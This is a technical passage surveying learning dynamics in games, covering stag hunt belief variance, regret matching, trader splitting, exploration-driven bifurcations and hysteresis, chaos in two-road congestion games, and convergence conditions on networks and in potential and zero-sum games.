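In smooth fictitious play, agents respond to beliefs about their opponents instead of reinforcing their own past actions. Each agent in the stag hunt has a belief $\mu$ about the share of others who hunt stag, and hunts stag with the logit probability $f(\mu)$. It then moves its belief towards the share it observes, $\bar x$:

$$\dot\mu = \frac{\bar x-\mu}{n_0+t},$$

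where $n_0$ is the number of observations that its starting belief is worth.

The observed share is the average of $f(\mu)$ over all agents. To see how variance affects it, expand $f$ around the average belief $\bar\mu$:

$$f(\mu) \approx f(\bar\mu) + f'(\bar\mu)(\mu-\bar\mu) + \tfrac12 f''(\bar\mu)(\mu-\bar\mu)^2.$$

The middle term averages to zero, which leaves

$$\bar x \approx f(\bar\mu) + \tfrac12 f''(\bar\mu)\,V, \qquad \dot{\bar\mu} \approx \frac{f(\bar\mu)+\tfrac12 f''(\bar\mu)V-\bar\mu}{n_0+t},$$

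with $V$ now the variance of beliefs. Hu, Soh and Piliouras (2023), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Multi-Population Learning in Network Games*, use this approximation, called moment closure because it drops the skewness and all higher moments.

At an exploration rate of 0.5, the stag hunt's tipping point is 76.5%. If every hunter believes that 78% of the others hunt stag, 79.6% hunt stag, beliefs rise, and the population ends near "all stag". If instead half expect 68% and half expect 88%, the average is still 78%, but only 73.4% hunt stag (the approximation gives 72.7%), so the average belief falls. It drops below 76.5% while the two groups are still about 13 percentage points apart. By then the agents have collected slightly more than half as many observations as their starting beliefs count for. The two groups' beliefs eventually converge at the hare equilibrium.

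The sign of $f''$ determines which equilibrium a small variance in starting beliefs favours. The logit curve bends downwards where stag is the more likely choice and upwards where it is less likely. Variance therefore makes stag harder to reach when the tipping point is above one half and easier when it is below. In both cases it favours the risk-dominant equilibrium, as lasting differences in thresholds did.

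This qualifies the main example in Hu, Soh and Piliouras. They start two populations in a stag hunt with an average belief of 30%, and find that a small variance leads to hare and a large one to stag. They conclude that differences in belief can help select highly desirable equilibria. With the stag hunt payoffs used here, no amount of variance could lead to stag from a 30% average, because at most 45% of hunters could believe that more than two thirds of the others hunt stag. If hunters play best replies, at most 45% would then hunt stag, and the optimists' beliefs would fall. Variance can lead to stag from that average only if the share of stag hunters needed to make stag the best reply is below about 55%.

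### Why differences shrink when agents share feedback

Smooth regret matching, the rule in the 2025 paper by Hu and colleagues, is closely related. An agent's regret for an action is how much better that action would have done than the agent's own policy. Each agent averages its regrets over time and applies the logit rule to the averages.

For two actions, only the difference between the two average regrets matters. Call it $D$. The agent's own payoff appears in both regrets and cancels, so $D$ is a running average of the payoff advantage of stag:

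$$\dot D = \frac{(u_S-u_H)-D}{t}.$$

All agents in a population face the same payoffs $u_S$ and $u_H$, so subtracting one agent's equation from another's cancels the payoffs and leaves $\dot g = -g/t$, where $g$ is the gap between the two agents. The gap therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, and the variance across the population in proportion to $1/t^2$. Beliefs converge at the same rate in smooth fictitious play.

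Measuring time as $\tau = \ln t$ removes the division by $t$, and once the variance is negligible, the agents' policies follow smooth Q-learning. Hu and colleagues use this to prove convergence to quantal response equilibria. Weighted zero-sum games, where one side's gain is a fixed multiple of the other's loss, have only one such equilibrium, but weighted potential games may have several. The average and the gaps both change on the scale of $\tau$, so initial differences have time to push the average across a separatrix before they vanish.

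The published proof simplifies by giving every agent the population's average regret. In fact, agents with different policies earn different payoffs, so their regrets differ even when they face the same opponents. Under logit choice the simplification is harmless, because an agent's own payoff shifts all its regrets equally and leaves its choices unchanged. But Hu and colleagues also extend the result to any smooth choice rule and to older forms of regret matching. Some of those rules respond to the size of a regret as well as to differences between regrets, and for them the proof leaves out the variation caused by agents' own payoffs.

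The theorem also assumes that agents know what every action would have earned against the average opponent, and that they give new evidence the same weight. *Heterogeneous beliefs and local information in stochastic fictitious play* (Fudenberg and Takahashi, 2011) relaxes both assumptions. Its agents see only their own matches, and in one version some agents play more often than others. Beliefs still converge if the pattern of matching stays fixed and the population is large relative to the steepness of the agents' responses. Population size matters because no agent plays itself, so the average behaviour of two agents' opponents can differ by up to $1/(M-1)$ in a population of $M$.

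Fudenberg and Takahashi also simulated a coordination game with two equally good actions, A and B. When most agents initially expected A, the population was very likely to settle on A. But when the minority that expected B held its belief much more firmly, the population usually settled on B. Firm beliefs take more contrary evidence to change, so the majority changed its beliefs first. The effect was stronger when agents saw only their own matches. Hu, Soh and Piliouras rule out this case by assuming that all starting beliefs are worth the same number of observations, so a measure of how far beliefs are spread would not capture the effect of firmness.

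### What the simulations of regret matching show

Hu and colleagues tested their equations in six two-population games, with 100 agents in each population and 50 independent runs of each setting. Three were weighted zero-sum games: a presidential election game, an asymmetric version of matching pennies, and rock-paper-scissors. The other three were the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the battle of the sexes. In every game, average behaviour converged to a quantal response equilibrium, along a path that closely matched the equations. In further simulations on networks of populations, a larger initial variance in beliefs delayed agreement.

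At the exploration rate Hu and colleagues used, only the battle of the sexes had more than one equilibrium, so it was the only game in which they could test equilibrium selection. In their detailed example, they drew the agents' starting regrets from a distribution with several peaks, and no more than 2% of the agents started with the same combination of regrets.

These starting regrets determined which equilibrium the populations reached, but the example doesn't isolate the effect of variance, because Hu and colleagues don't report a comparison in this game that changes only the variance and holds the average fixed. They say only that differences between agents "may influence equilibrium selection". The stag hunt comparison by Hu, Soh and Piliouras is better evidence about variance because it did hold the average fixed.

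The starting point can matter less under other learning rules. Hu, Leung and colleagues simulated a choice between Mac and Windows computers, each more valuable the more people use it. When the initial share of Mac users was slightly below the critical mass, populations of Cross learners and of agents that followed the gradient of their expected reward all ended up with Windows. Populations of Q-learners did not, which suggests that they are less sensitive to the starting point. *The Dynamics of Q-learning in Population Games* (2022) adds that the replicator model of Q-learning is inappropriate for large populations, while a continuity equation describes them accurately from different starting points.

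### Identical traders who split into groups

Differences can also appear among agents that start out identical. Nicole and Sollich (2017), in *Dynamical selection of Nash equilibria using Experience Weighted Attraction Learning*, studied traders who each choose one of two markets every round and offer to buy or sell one unit there at a random price. The market sets a trading price, rejects offers to buy below it or sell above it, and pairs the remaining buyers and sellers at random. Paired traders earn the difference between their offer and the trading price, and the rest earn nothing. One class of traders buys 20% of the time and the other buys 80% of the time. Within a class, all traders are alike.

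Each trader keeps a score for each market, called an attraction. If the trader chose market $m$ and earned $S$, the two scores change to

$$A_m \leftarrow (1-r)A_m + rS, \qquad A_{\text{other}} \leftarrow (1-\alpha r)A_{\text{other}}.$$

The trader then chooses by the logit rule with exploration rate $T$. A small $r$ means a long memory, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the score of the unvisited market fades. This fading can divide the traders. A trader who has had good luck in market 1 goes there more often, so the score for market 2 fades and the trader returns to market 2 even less. Gaps between traders can grow because they learn only about the market they visit, whereas under regret matching every agent learns about every action, so gaps close.

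Nash equilibrium doesn't determine whether the split happens. Average payoffs depend only on the ratio of buyers to sellers in each market, and at this equilibrium the two markets are equally good for each class. The equilibrium conditions therefore fix only the average share of the first class that goes to market 1, which is about 42% in the main example. Three kinds of behaviour produce that average.

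| Type of equilibrium | What traders in the first class do | When learning leads to it |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous mixed | everyone goes to market 1 about 42% of the time | $\alpha$ below a first threshold |
| Heterogeneous mixed | one group keeps switching, another always uses the same market | $\alpha$ between two thresholds |
| Heterogeneous pure | about 42% always use market 1, the rest always use market 2 | $\alpha$ above the second threshold |

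Nicole and Sollich argue that learning should approach a Nash equilibrium when memory becomes very long, unused scores stop fading and traders stop exploring, so that $r$, $\alpha$ and $T$ all go to zero. But the outcome depends on the order and relative speed at which they do so. Nicole and Sollich take the long-memory limit first. Both thresholds for $\alpha$ then shrink towards zero as exploration falls, the first exponentially in $1/T$. If $\alpha$ reaches zero before $T$, or falls fast enough alongside it, all traders in a class end up with the same mixed policy. If $\alpha$ falls more slowly, it stays above both thresholds and the class splits. If $\alpha$ stays between the thresholds, the class reaches the partly mixed state, which Nicole and Sollich believe nobody had reported before in games of this type.

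For a split to last, traders must move between the groups equally easily in both directions. A trader with a long memory changes groups only after a rare run of luck. The probability of such a run is roughly $e^{-K/r}$, where $K$ measures how hard the group is to leave. If $K$ were larger for one group, nearly everyone would eventually collect there. The number of traders at each market affects payoffs and therefore $K$, and the split settles where $K$ is the same for both groups.

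Simulations with 20,000 traders mostly agreed with this analysis. At an exploration rate of 0.11, traders formed a single group when $\alpha$ was 0.01, although with a shorter memory they first split temporarily. When $\alpha$ was well above the second threshold of about 0.07, they formed two groups, each loyal to one market. In the intermediate case, the theory predicted two groups but the simulation produced three. The population stayed near this state for a time that depended on the number of traders, then moved to a different equilibrium. The partly mixed state may therefore be permanent only in an infinite population.

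## Can unequal exploration or learning rates cause sudden switches or chaos?

In the models so far, each agent's exploration rate stayed fixed while it learned, but programmers often start an agent with a high rate and lower it as the agent gains experience. As the rate changes, an equilibrium can disappear and play can jump to another one, even though the payoffs stay the same. Large learning rates make agents overshoot, and their behaviour may never settle.

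### How exploration removes an equilibrium

Suppose two learners play the battle of the sexes with payoffs of 10 and 5, where agent 1 prefers football and agent 2 prefers ballet. Let $x$ and $y$ be their probabilities of choosing football, and $T_1$ and $T_2$ their exploration rates. The conditions that Leonardos and Piliouras use to locate quantal response equilibria become

$$15y - 5 = T_1\ln\frac{x}{1-x}, \qquad 15x - 10 = T_2\ln\frac{y}{1-y}.$$

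Both agents start at ballet, agent 2's favourite, and agent 1 barely explores, so $T_1$ is close to zero. Agent 1 then stays at ballet as long as $y$ is below 1/3. With $x$ close to zero, the second condition gives

$$y = \frac{1}{1+e^{10/T_2}}.$$

As agent 2 explores more, its probability of going to football rises from 0.7% at $T_2 = 2$ to 27% at $T_2 = 10$, and reaches 1/3 at $T_2 = 10/\ln 2$, or about 14.4. Beyond that point, football is the better choice for agent 1, so agent 1 switches. With agent 1 now at football, agent 2's probability of going there jumps from 33% to 59%.

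If agent 2 now explores less again, the agents don't go back to ballet. With agent 1 at football, agent 2 chooses football more than half the time at every exploration rate, so agent 1 has no reason to leave. When $T_2$ is back at 2, agent 2 goes to football 92% of the time. The payoffs and exploration rates are the same as at the start, but the agents now meet at agent 1's favourite place, a dependence on the past called hysteresis.

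The jump looks less abrupt if agent 1 also explores a little. The table shows agent 1's probability of choosing football at each resting point when $T_1 = 1$.

| $T_2$ | Stable state near ballet | Unstable state | Stable state near football |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 54% | over 99% |
| 5 | 5% | 39% | over 99% |
| 6 | 13% | 24% | over 99% |
| 7 | none | none | 99% |

As $T_2$ rises, the stable state near ballet and the unstable state approach each other. They meet at 19%, when $T_2$ is about 6.1, and disappear. This is a saddle-node bifurcation, like the one that ended stag hunting when hunters became too diverse. Just before the bifurcation, a small disturbance can push the agents across the unstable state.

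### Who loses its favourite?

The critical value of $T_2$ falls sharply as agent 1 explores more, from 14.4 to 12.0 at $T_1 = 0.1$, 8.1 at $T_1 = 0.5$ and 4.4 at $T_1 = 2$. Because the agents' roles in the game are symmetric, the football equilibrium disappears in the same way when agent 1 explores much more than agent 2. On a plot of $T_1$ against $T_2$, the two curves of critical values meet at a cusp, where both rates are about 3.64. If both rates are higher than that, there is only one quantal response equilibrium.

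Suppose both agents explore so much that only this equilibrium is left, and then reduce their exploration rates. If agent 1 stops exploring first, agent 2 is still choosing almost at random. Football is agent 1's better reply to random choices, so agent 1 settles on football and agent 2 later follows. If agent 2 stops first, both end at ballet. If the rates fall exactly together, the agents pass through the cusp, and a tiny difference between them decides the outcome. Leonardos and Piliouras found the same sensitivity in simulations of a similar game, where changing only agent 2's exploration schedule led to a different equilibrium.

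In other games, the agent that explores longer can gain. In the earlier game where each side demands 4 or 6 units, demanding 4 is the better reply to an opponent who chooses at random. Suppose agent 1 starts out getting 6 and barely explores. Once agent 2's exploration rate passes $4/\ln 2$, or about 5.8, agent 2 demands 6 more than a third of the time, so agent 1 switches to 4. Agent 2 then keeps demanding 6 after it stops exploring. As with fast and slow populations, which agent wins depends on the best reply to an opponent who chooses at random.

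In the two-agent stag hunt, exploration can switch the agents only from stag to hare. If agent 1 barely explores, both abandon stag when agent 2's exploration rate passes $2/\ln 2$, about 2.9. No amount of exploration by agent 2 would return them to stag, because agent 2 hunts stag less than half the time against a hare hunter, whatever its exploration rate, and hunting stag is worthwhile for agent 1 only if that probability is above 2/3.

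Leonardos and Piliouras proved that the effect of exploration in two-action coordination games depends on each agent's probability of using a given action at the mixed equilibrium. If both probabilities are above one half, or both are below it, as in the stag hunt, enough exploration by a single agent leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium once exploration stops, whatever the starting point. If one probability is above one half and the other is below it, as in the battle of the sexes, the outcome depends on how much and when each agent explores.

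A temporary burst of exploration by one agent can change payoffs by an arbitrarily large amount. Leonardos and Piliouras constructed a stag hunt in which each agent gets $2M$ at the better equilibrium and 2 at the risk-dominant one, and the tipping point is 2/3 for every value of $M$. In this game, such a burst can reduce both agents' payoffs from $2M$ to 2. In another of their games, where the better equilibrium is also risk-dominant, it can raise both payoffs from 2 to $2M$.

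They also simulated a potential game with ten actions per agent, starting near each of the 100 pairs of actions. After both agents had raised and then lowered their exploration rates, every run ended at the potential function's highest value, 10. When agent 2 explored less, every run ended at 9.561, even those that started near the best outcome. Exploration removed the effect of the starting point in both cases, but the outcome still depended on how much each agent had explored.

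### Using a temporary change to get a lasting one

Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2017), in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, proposed using hysteresis deliberately. In their example, two agents start at an equilibrium where they get 5 and 4, while at the other equilibrium they would get 10 and 2. Agent 1's exploration rate is 1 and agent 2's is 2. Agent 1's rate then rises until only one quantal response equilibrium is left, and returns to 1. Afterward, agent 1 chooses its action from the other equilibrium 99.7% of the time, and agent 2 chooses its own action from that equilibrium 73% of the time. Their combined expected payoff is about 8.7, up from about 7.5 at the start.

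Here agent 1 did the extra exploring and still got its favourite, which seems to be the reverse of what happened to agent 2 above. The effect of exploration depends on how large it is relative to an agent's payoffs. Multiplying agent 2's payoffs by 2.5 turns this game into the battle of the sexes with payoffs of 10 and 5, and agent 2's exploration rate of 2 becomes 5, which is above the cusp value of 3.64 throughout. So when agent 1's rate comes down and a second stable state reappears, agent 1 is exploring less relative to its payoffs than agent 2, and both are already near agent 1's favourite. Agent 1's rate needs to change only modestly, since the original equilibrium disappears when that rate reaches about 1.5.

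A flat tax could have the same effect. If a tax takes a share $\tau$ of every payoff, an agent with exploration rate $T$ behaves like an untaxed agent with rate $T/(1-\tau)$. In this example, a temporary tax on agent 1 of slightly more than a third would move the agents to the equilibrium with the higher total. Yang and colleagues point out that such a measure has a finite cost because it can end once the agents have switched. But whoever imposes it must know the payoffs and exploration rates well enough to predict where the switch will lead.

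*Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (2010) had already traced paths of this kind for players with separate rationality parameters, which are the inverse of exploration rates. *Singularities and Catastrophes in Economics* (2019) illustrates the effects of varying the two parameters in the battle of the sexes game.

Unequal exploration can also create a stable state that has no counterpart among the Nash equilibria. Kianercy and Galstyan found such states in some games with a single Nash equilibrium, and showed that they cannot occur in those games if both agents have the same exploration rate. For example, suppose agent 2 gets 5 extra points whenever it hunts stag. Stag is then always its better choice, and "both hunt stag" is the only Nash equilibrium. But if agent 2 has an exploration rate of 3 and agent 1 barely explores, agent 1 can get stuck hunting hare.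 Against a hare hunter, agent 2 hunts stag only 58% of the time, and stag is better for agent 1 only if agent 2 hunts it more than 67% of the time. This state disappears when agent 2's rate falls below $1/\ln 2$, about 1.4.

### Many kinds of driver and two roads

These results treat learning steps as infinitely small. Under that assumption, Kianercy and Galstyan proved that two Q-learners with two actions each always converge if both explore. In log-odds coordinates, exploration makes every region of states shrink at the rate $T_1 + T_2$, which rules out permanent cycles. The result no longer holds when a learner takes steps large enough to overshoot its target.

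Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, studied large steps in a congestion game, where an action becomes more costly as more agents choose it. A very large population of drivers chooses between two roads. The drivers belong to types, which differ in learning rate and in how often they initially take road 1. Let $Q$ be the size of the population and $m$ the share of all drivers on road 1. The costs of the two roads are

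$$C_1 = \alpha Q m, \qquad C_2 = \beta Q(1-m),$$

which are equal when $m = b = \beta/(\alpha+\beta)$.

Drivers learn by multiplicative weights. Each driver gives each road a weight, multiplies it by $(1-\varepsilon)^{\text{cost}}$ after every round, and picks a road with probability proportional to its weight. If drivers of type $i$ take road 1 with probability $x_i$ in one round, their probability in the next is

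$$x_i' = \frac{x_i}{x_i + (1-x_i)\,e^{a_i(m-b)}}, \qquad a_i = Q(\alpha+\beta)\ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon_i}.$$

The scaled learning rate $a_i$ grows with both the number of drivers and $\varepsilon_i$, so more traffic can make the system unstable even if every $\varepsilon_i$ stays the same.

With thousands of types, this seems to require thousands of equations, but one is enough. In terms of log-odds, the rule is

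$$\ln\frac{x_i'}{1-x_i'} = \ln\frac{x_i}{1-x_i} - a_i(m-b).$$

All types respond to the same signal, $m-b$, and differ only in how strongly they respond. Let $s$ be the sum of this signal over all past rounds. Together with the starting point and the learning rates, $s$ gives every type's current behaviour and therefore the total share $m(s)$. The whole system follows the one-dimensional map

$$s' = s + m(s) - b.$$

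The game has infinitely many Nash equilibria if there are at least two types, because equilibrium requires only that the average of the $x_i$ equal $b$. But drivers can reach only one of them from a given starting point. Every type uses road 1 less as $s$ increases, so $m(s) = b$ at exactly one value of $s$.

In Bielawski and colleagues' main example, half the drivers are slow learners who start with a 20% chance of taking road 1. The others start at 60% and learn three times as fast. At equilibrium, 30% of all drivers take road 1. If learning converges, 17% of the slow learners and 43% of the fast learners end up taking road 1. If both groups learned equally fast, the shares would be 13% and 47%, and if their speeds were reversed, they would be 8% and 52%. The group that learns faster makes more of the adjustment. The relative speeds determine which equilibrium the drivers can reach, though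 whether learning converges to it depends partly on the overall speed.

### From convergence to chaos

The next table follows this example for two sets of learning rates. The slow and fast types have rates of 2 and 6 in the first set, and 12.2 and 36.6 in the second, which Bielawski and colleagues also simulated. Each entry is the share taking road 1.

| Round | Rates 2 and 6: all drivers | Rates 12.2 and 36.6: slow type | Fast type | All drivers |
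|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 31% | 7% | 4% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 60% | almost 100% | 80% |
| 3 | 30% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 4 | 30% | 12% | 18% | 15% |
| 5 | 30% | 46% | 98% | 72% |
| 6 | 30% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 7 | 30% | 16% | 38% | 27% |
| 8 | 30% | 21% | 66% | 44% |
| 9 | 30% | 5% | 1% | 3% |

Road 1 is too crowded at the start, so drivers move away from it. About the right number leave at the lower rates, but at the higher rates nearly everyone leaves, and then most drivers return to the almost empty road at the same time.

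The slope of the map shows how fast is too fast. If type $i$ makes up a share $\mu_i$ of the population, the slope is

$$1 - \sum_i \mu_i a_i x_i(1-x_i).$$

Since $x_i(1-x_i)$ is at most 1/4, the slope stays between −1 and 1 when every learning rate is below 8. Each round then brings $s$ closer to its equilibrium value, and Bielawski and colleagues use this to prove that learning converges from every starting point. The same formula gives a slightly stronger result. It contains only a weighted average of the rates, so learning converges if that average is below 8, even if some types learn faster.

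Unequal learning rates are therefore not the cause of the instability, and adding slow learners can remove it. If all drivers in this example had a rate of 14, the equilibrium would be unstable. If half of them had a rate of 1 instead, the average would be 7.5 and learning would converge.

The limit of 8 is sufficient but not always necessary. In the two-type example, the equilibrium stays stable to small disturbances until the rates reach about 4.6 and 13.7. At 6 and 18, the share on road 1 alternates between 7% and 53%.

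Bielawski and colleagues proved that the system is chaotic at very high learning rates if the two roads respond differently to traffic ($b \neq 1/2$). At such rates, almost all drivers take road 1 when $s$ is below zero, and almost none do when $s$ is above zero. So $s$ rises by about $1-b$ in a round that starts below zero and falls by about $b$ in one that starts above it. With $b = 0.3$, there is a starting value near zero from which $s$ first moves slightly down, then jumps to about 0.7, and then falls to about 0.4. The proof uses such a sequence, in which $s$ first moves in one direction but after three rounds is on the other side of its starting value. For a continuous one-dimensional map, this implies a cycle that repeats every three rounds. A theorem by Li and Yorke then implies chaos, and another by Sharkovsky implies cycles of every length.

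Chaos here means that there is an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them come arbitrarily close together and move apart again infinitely often. This set may be small, so the theorem doesn't imply that a typical starting point leads to irregular behaviour. The theorem also requires every type to learn fast, and it gives no numerical threshold above which chaos must occur.

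These limits are specific to multiplicative weights. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos showed that rules that approach the same replicator equation when their steps are small can behave very differently when their steps are large. Forgetting past rounds can also prevent chaos. *Memory loss can prevent chaos in games dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2023) studies a simpler version of the game in which the whole population has one learning rate. In the extreme case, drivers respond only to the last round's delays, so the more traffic road 1 has in one round, the less it has in the next. Traffic can then alternate between two states, but it cannot follow a more complicated pattern.

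### What remains predictable

Even in chaos, the average share of drivers on road 1 converges to its equilibrium value. In each round, $s$ changes by $m-b$, so after $n$ rounds

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} m_t - b = \frac{s_n-s_0}{n}.$$

When $s$ is very high, few drivers use road 1 and $s$ falls, and when $s$ is very low, it rises. So $s$ stays within fixed limits, and the right-hand side shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. In the irregular example above, the average over ten rounds is 28.6%, already close to 30%. Because costs are proportional to traffic, the average cost of each road also converges to its equilibrium value.

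Bielawski and colleagues found the same regularity with 999 types, whose learning rates ranged from 6 to 42. The types' behaviour was still erratic after 20,000 rounds, yet the average costs of the two roads converged within a few dozen rounds. They connect this to the El Farol bar problem, a model in which people want to visit a bar only if fewer than 60% of the population goes. Attendance keeps fluctuating, but its average stays near 60%.

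The average for each type is less predictable. In the two-type example, it usually differs from the type's share at equilibrium and changes irregularly as the learning rates rise. From some starting points, a type's average may not converge. An observer could therefore predict the average traffic on each road but not which drivers will use it.

Drivers are also worse off than the average road costs suggest, because more of them are on a road when it is crowded. The average cost per driver, relative to its value at equilibrium, is

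$$1 + \frac{\text{average of }(m-b)^2}{b(1-b)}.$$

Drivers' average cost is 25% higher than at equilibrium when the share alternates between 7% and 53%, and 38% higher over the ten irregular rounds in the table. However, Bielawski and colleagues found in their simulations that average cost can be lower in chaos than in some regular cycles.

### How much exploration does a network need?

Exploration can also stop learners from cycling. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* explains that when exploration pulls learners strongly enough towards an even mix of actions, only one equilibrium is left and learning converges to it.

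Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, calculated how much exploration is enough when each agent plays only with its neighbours on a network. Every pair of neighbours plays the same two-player game, and an agent uses one policy with all its neighbours. Smooth Q-learning has a single resting point, and reaches it from every mixed starting point, if every agent $k$ has

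$$T_k > \delta_I\,\rho(G).$$

The first factor, $\delta_I$, measures how far the interests of two neighbours coincide. If $A$ and $B$ are their payoff matrices, it is the largest factor by which $A + B^{\top}$ can stretch a vector. It is zero in a zero-sum game, where any positive exploration rate is enough. The second factor, $\rho(G)$, is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which agents are linked. It equals $N-1$ when all $N$ agents are linked to each other, but only 2 for a ring of any size.

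For two agents in the battle of the sexes, $\delta_I$ is 15 and $\rho(G)$ is 1, so the condition guarantees a single equilibrium when both exploration rates are above 15. This is about four times as much exploration as necessary, since the earlier exact calculation gave 3.64. A rate of 15 solves the selection problem by making the agents choose almost at random. Each goes to its favourite place only 53% of the time and has an expected payoff of about 3.7, less than the 5 that even the less favoured agent gets when they always meet.

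The earlier paper *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* gave conditions for fixed networks. Leonte and colleagues extend the approach to random networks, in which each pair of agents is linked with probability $p$. With probability at least $1-\epsilon$,

$$\rho(G) \le (N-1)p + \sqrt{2(N-1)p(1-p)\ln\tfrac{2N}{\epsilon}} + \tfrac23\ln\tfrac{2N}{\epsilon}.$$

The first term is the average number of neighbours. For 200 agents and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the bound is about 29 when $p = 0.05$ and about 181 when $p = 0.75$. The number of neighbours therefore matters much more than the number of agents. Sanders and colleagues had earlier found that learning often fails to converge with as few as five agents at low exploration rates, but in their model every agent interacted with all the others.

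Simulations of up to 200 agents were consistent with this. In a variant of rock-paper-scissors with $p = 0.05$, Q-learning converged at exploration rates below 2.0 even with more than 150 agents, whereas the formula would have required a rate of about 4.9 for 150 agents. At $p = 0.75$, learning could fail to converge with only 25 agents. The pattern was similar in games where payoffs differed from link to link, which the theorem doesn't cover.

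All agents in these simulations had the same exploration rate, so the simulations don't directly test whether unequal rates help. In networks with five communities, however, the communities with fewer internal links settled at lower exploration rates than the others, which is indirect evidence that unequal rates might help. Leonte and colleagues suggest that giving each community its own rate could allow less exploration overall.

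A short calculation supports this suggestion. Let $d_k$ be the difference between agent $k$'s current policy and its policy at a quantal response equilibrium. If distance from equilibrium is measured by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, its rate of change is at most

$$-\sum_k T_k\,|d_k|^2 + \delta_I\!\!\sum_{\text{links } k,l}\!\! |d_k|\,|d_l|.$$

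The product $|d_k|\,|d_l|$ is never more than half of $|d_k|^2 + |d_l|^2$, so the distance always shrinks if each agent's exploration rate is above $\delta_I/2$ times its number of neighbours. Suppose one agent has 100 neighbours, each linked only to it. The condition with one threshold for everyone requires rates above $10\,\delta_I$. The condition with separate thresholds requires more than $50\,\delta_I$ from the central agent but only more than $0.5\,\delta_I$ from each of the others. Unequal rates can let most agents explore far less, provided that the best-connected agents explore enough.

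Learning can also converge when everyone explores very little. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) studies a related process in which each agent has its own temperature, the equivalent of an exploration rate. In that model's units, the process converges from every starting point if all temperatures are above 1/2. If all temperatures are low enough and the game has a strict equilibrium, the process also converges from any point close enough to that equilibrium, and more sharply as temperatures fall. Neither result requires equal temperatures. At low temperatures, however, the starting point matters, and the process never converges in a rock-paper-scissors example with no strict equilibrium.

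These guarantees apply to agents that repeatedly play the same game. In stochastic games, agents' actions also change the situation they face next. *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Learning in Stochastic Games* (Geng, Barfuss and colleagues, 2026) describes learning dynamics in these games that include multiple stable outcomes, chaos and stable cooperation.

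## When can the outcome be predicted in advance?

We can try to predict four things about learning agents: whether their behaviour will settle, which set of states it can settle in, which state in that set it will reach, and how long it will take. All four are easy to predict for a single population playing the stag hunt under replicator dynamics. The starting share of stag players determines the outcome, and each tenfold reduction in its distance from the tipping point adds about 1.7 units of time to how long the population takes to settle. Differences between agents make some of these four things much harder to predict than others.

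### Games in which learning climbs

Leonardos and Piliouras's convergence argument for potential games also works when agents' payoffs differ in scale. In the weighted potential games that Hu and colleagues study, a switch by agent $k$ changes its payoff by a positive weight $w_k$ times the change in the potential $\varphi$. If agents learn by smooth Q-learning, the function to follow is

$$\Phi = \varphi + \sum_k \frac{T_k}{w_k}\,H_k,$$

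where $T_k$ is agent $k$'s exploration rate and $H_k$ is the entropy of its policy. Let $g_{ki}$ be the derivative of $\Phi$ with respect to $x_{ki}$, the agent's probability of choosing action $i$, and let $\bar g_k$ be the agent's average of these derivatives. The learning equation becomes $\dot x_{ki} = \beta_k w_k\,x_{ki}(g_{ki}-\bar g_k)$, with $\beta_k$ as the learning speed, and therefore

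$$\dot\Phi = \sum_k \beta_k w_k \sum_i x_{ki}\,(g_{ki}-\bar g_k)^2 \;\ge\; 0.$$

Each agent contributes a variance multiplied by a positive number to the rate of change of $\Phi$, so no agent can decrease $\Phi$. Because $\Phi$ has an upper limit, learning must approach states where all the variances are zero, which are the quantal response equilibria. $\Phi$ is therefore a Lyapunov function, a function that changes in only one direction until the system comes to rest. It exists however much agents differ in stakes, speed or exploration. For example, tripling the row agent's payoffs in the battle of the sexes triples $w_1$ and leaves $\varphi$ unchanged.

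However, the weights must be positive. If one agent gains when $\varphi$ rises and another loses, the second agent's term is negative and $\Phi$ can fall. The steps must also be small. The congestion game in the previous section has a potential, but drivers are certain to converge only if their learning rates are below 8.

Hu and colleagues conclude that agents in weighted potential games converge to a connected set of quantal response equilibria. If the equilibria are isolated points, a connected set can contain only one of them, so each run converges to one equilibrium, but the theorem doesn't determine which one. If the equilibria form a continuous line, convergence to the line does not guarantee convergence to a single point on it.

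*Natural Selection as an Inhibitor of Genetic Diversity* (Mehta, Panageas and Piliouras, 2014) studies a step-by-step version of replicator dynamics for two agents who always receive the same payoff. It shows that if no row or column of the payoff table contains the same number twice, learning converges to a single pure equilibrium from almost every starting point. In one example, the payoff rows are (1, 4), (4, 1) and (2, 3). When the column agent plays both columns with equal probability, every row has an expected payoff of 2.5, and there is a line of mixed equilibria. Learning still almost always ends at one of the two outcomes with a payoff of 4.

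### Games with only one possible end

Weighted zero-sum games have only one quantal response equilibrium, and learning with exploration converges to it. The reason is clearest for smooth Q-learning. Let $\omega_k$ be the positive weights for which the agents' weighted payoffs add up to zero, let $p$ be a quantal response equilibrium, and measure the distance to it by

$$D = \sum_k \frac{\omega_k}{\beta_k}\sum_i p_{ki}\ln\frac{p_{ki}}{x_{ki}}.$$

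When we differentiate $D$, the payoff terms cancel because the game is zero-sum, which leaves

$$\dot D = -\sum_k \omega_k T_k \sum_i (p_{ki}-x_{ki})(\ln p_{ki}-\ln x_{ki}).$$

Every term in the inner sum is positive unless $x_{ki}$ equals $p_{ki}$, so the distance always shrinks. There cannot be a second equilibrium, because agents who started there would stay there, and their distance to $p$ would not shrink. The formula also implies that $D$ falls at least as fast as $e^{-ct}$, where $c$ is the smallest $\beta_k T_k$ among the agents.

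In Hu and colleagues' asymmetric matching pennies, the row agent gets 2 if both agents choose heads, −2 if only the row agent chooses heads, 0 if only the column agent does, and 2 if both choose tails. The column agent loses twice what the row agent gains. At an exploration rate of 1, the row agent ends up choosing heads 32% of the time and the column agent 54%, compared with 33% and 67% at the Nash equilibrium. They reach this outcome wherever they start and however much their learning speeds differ.

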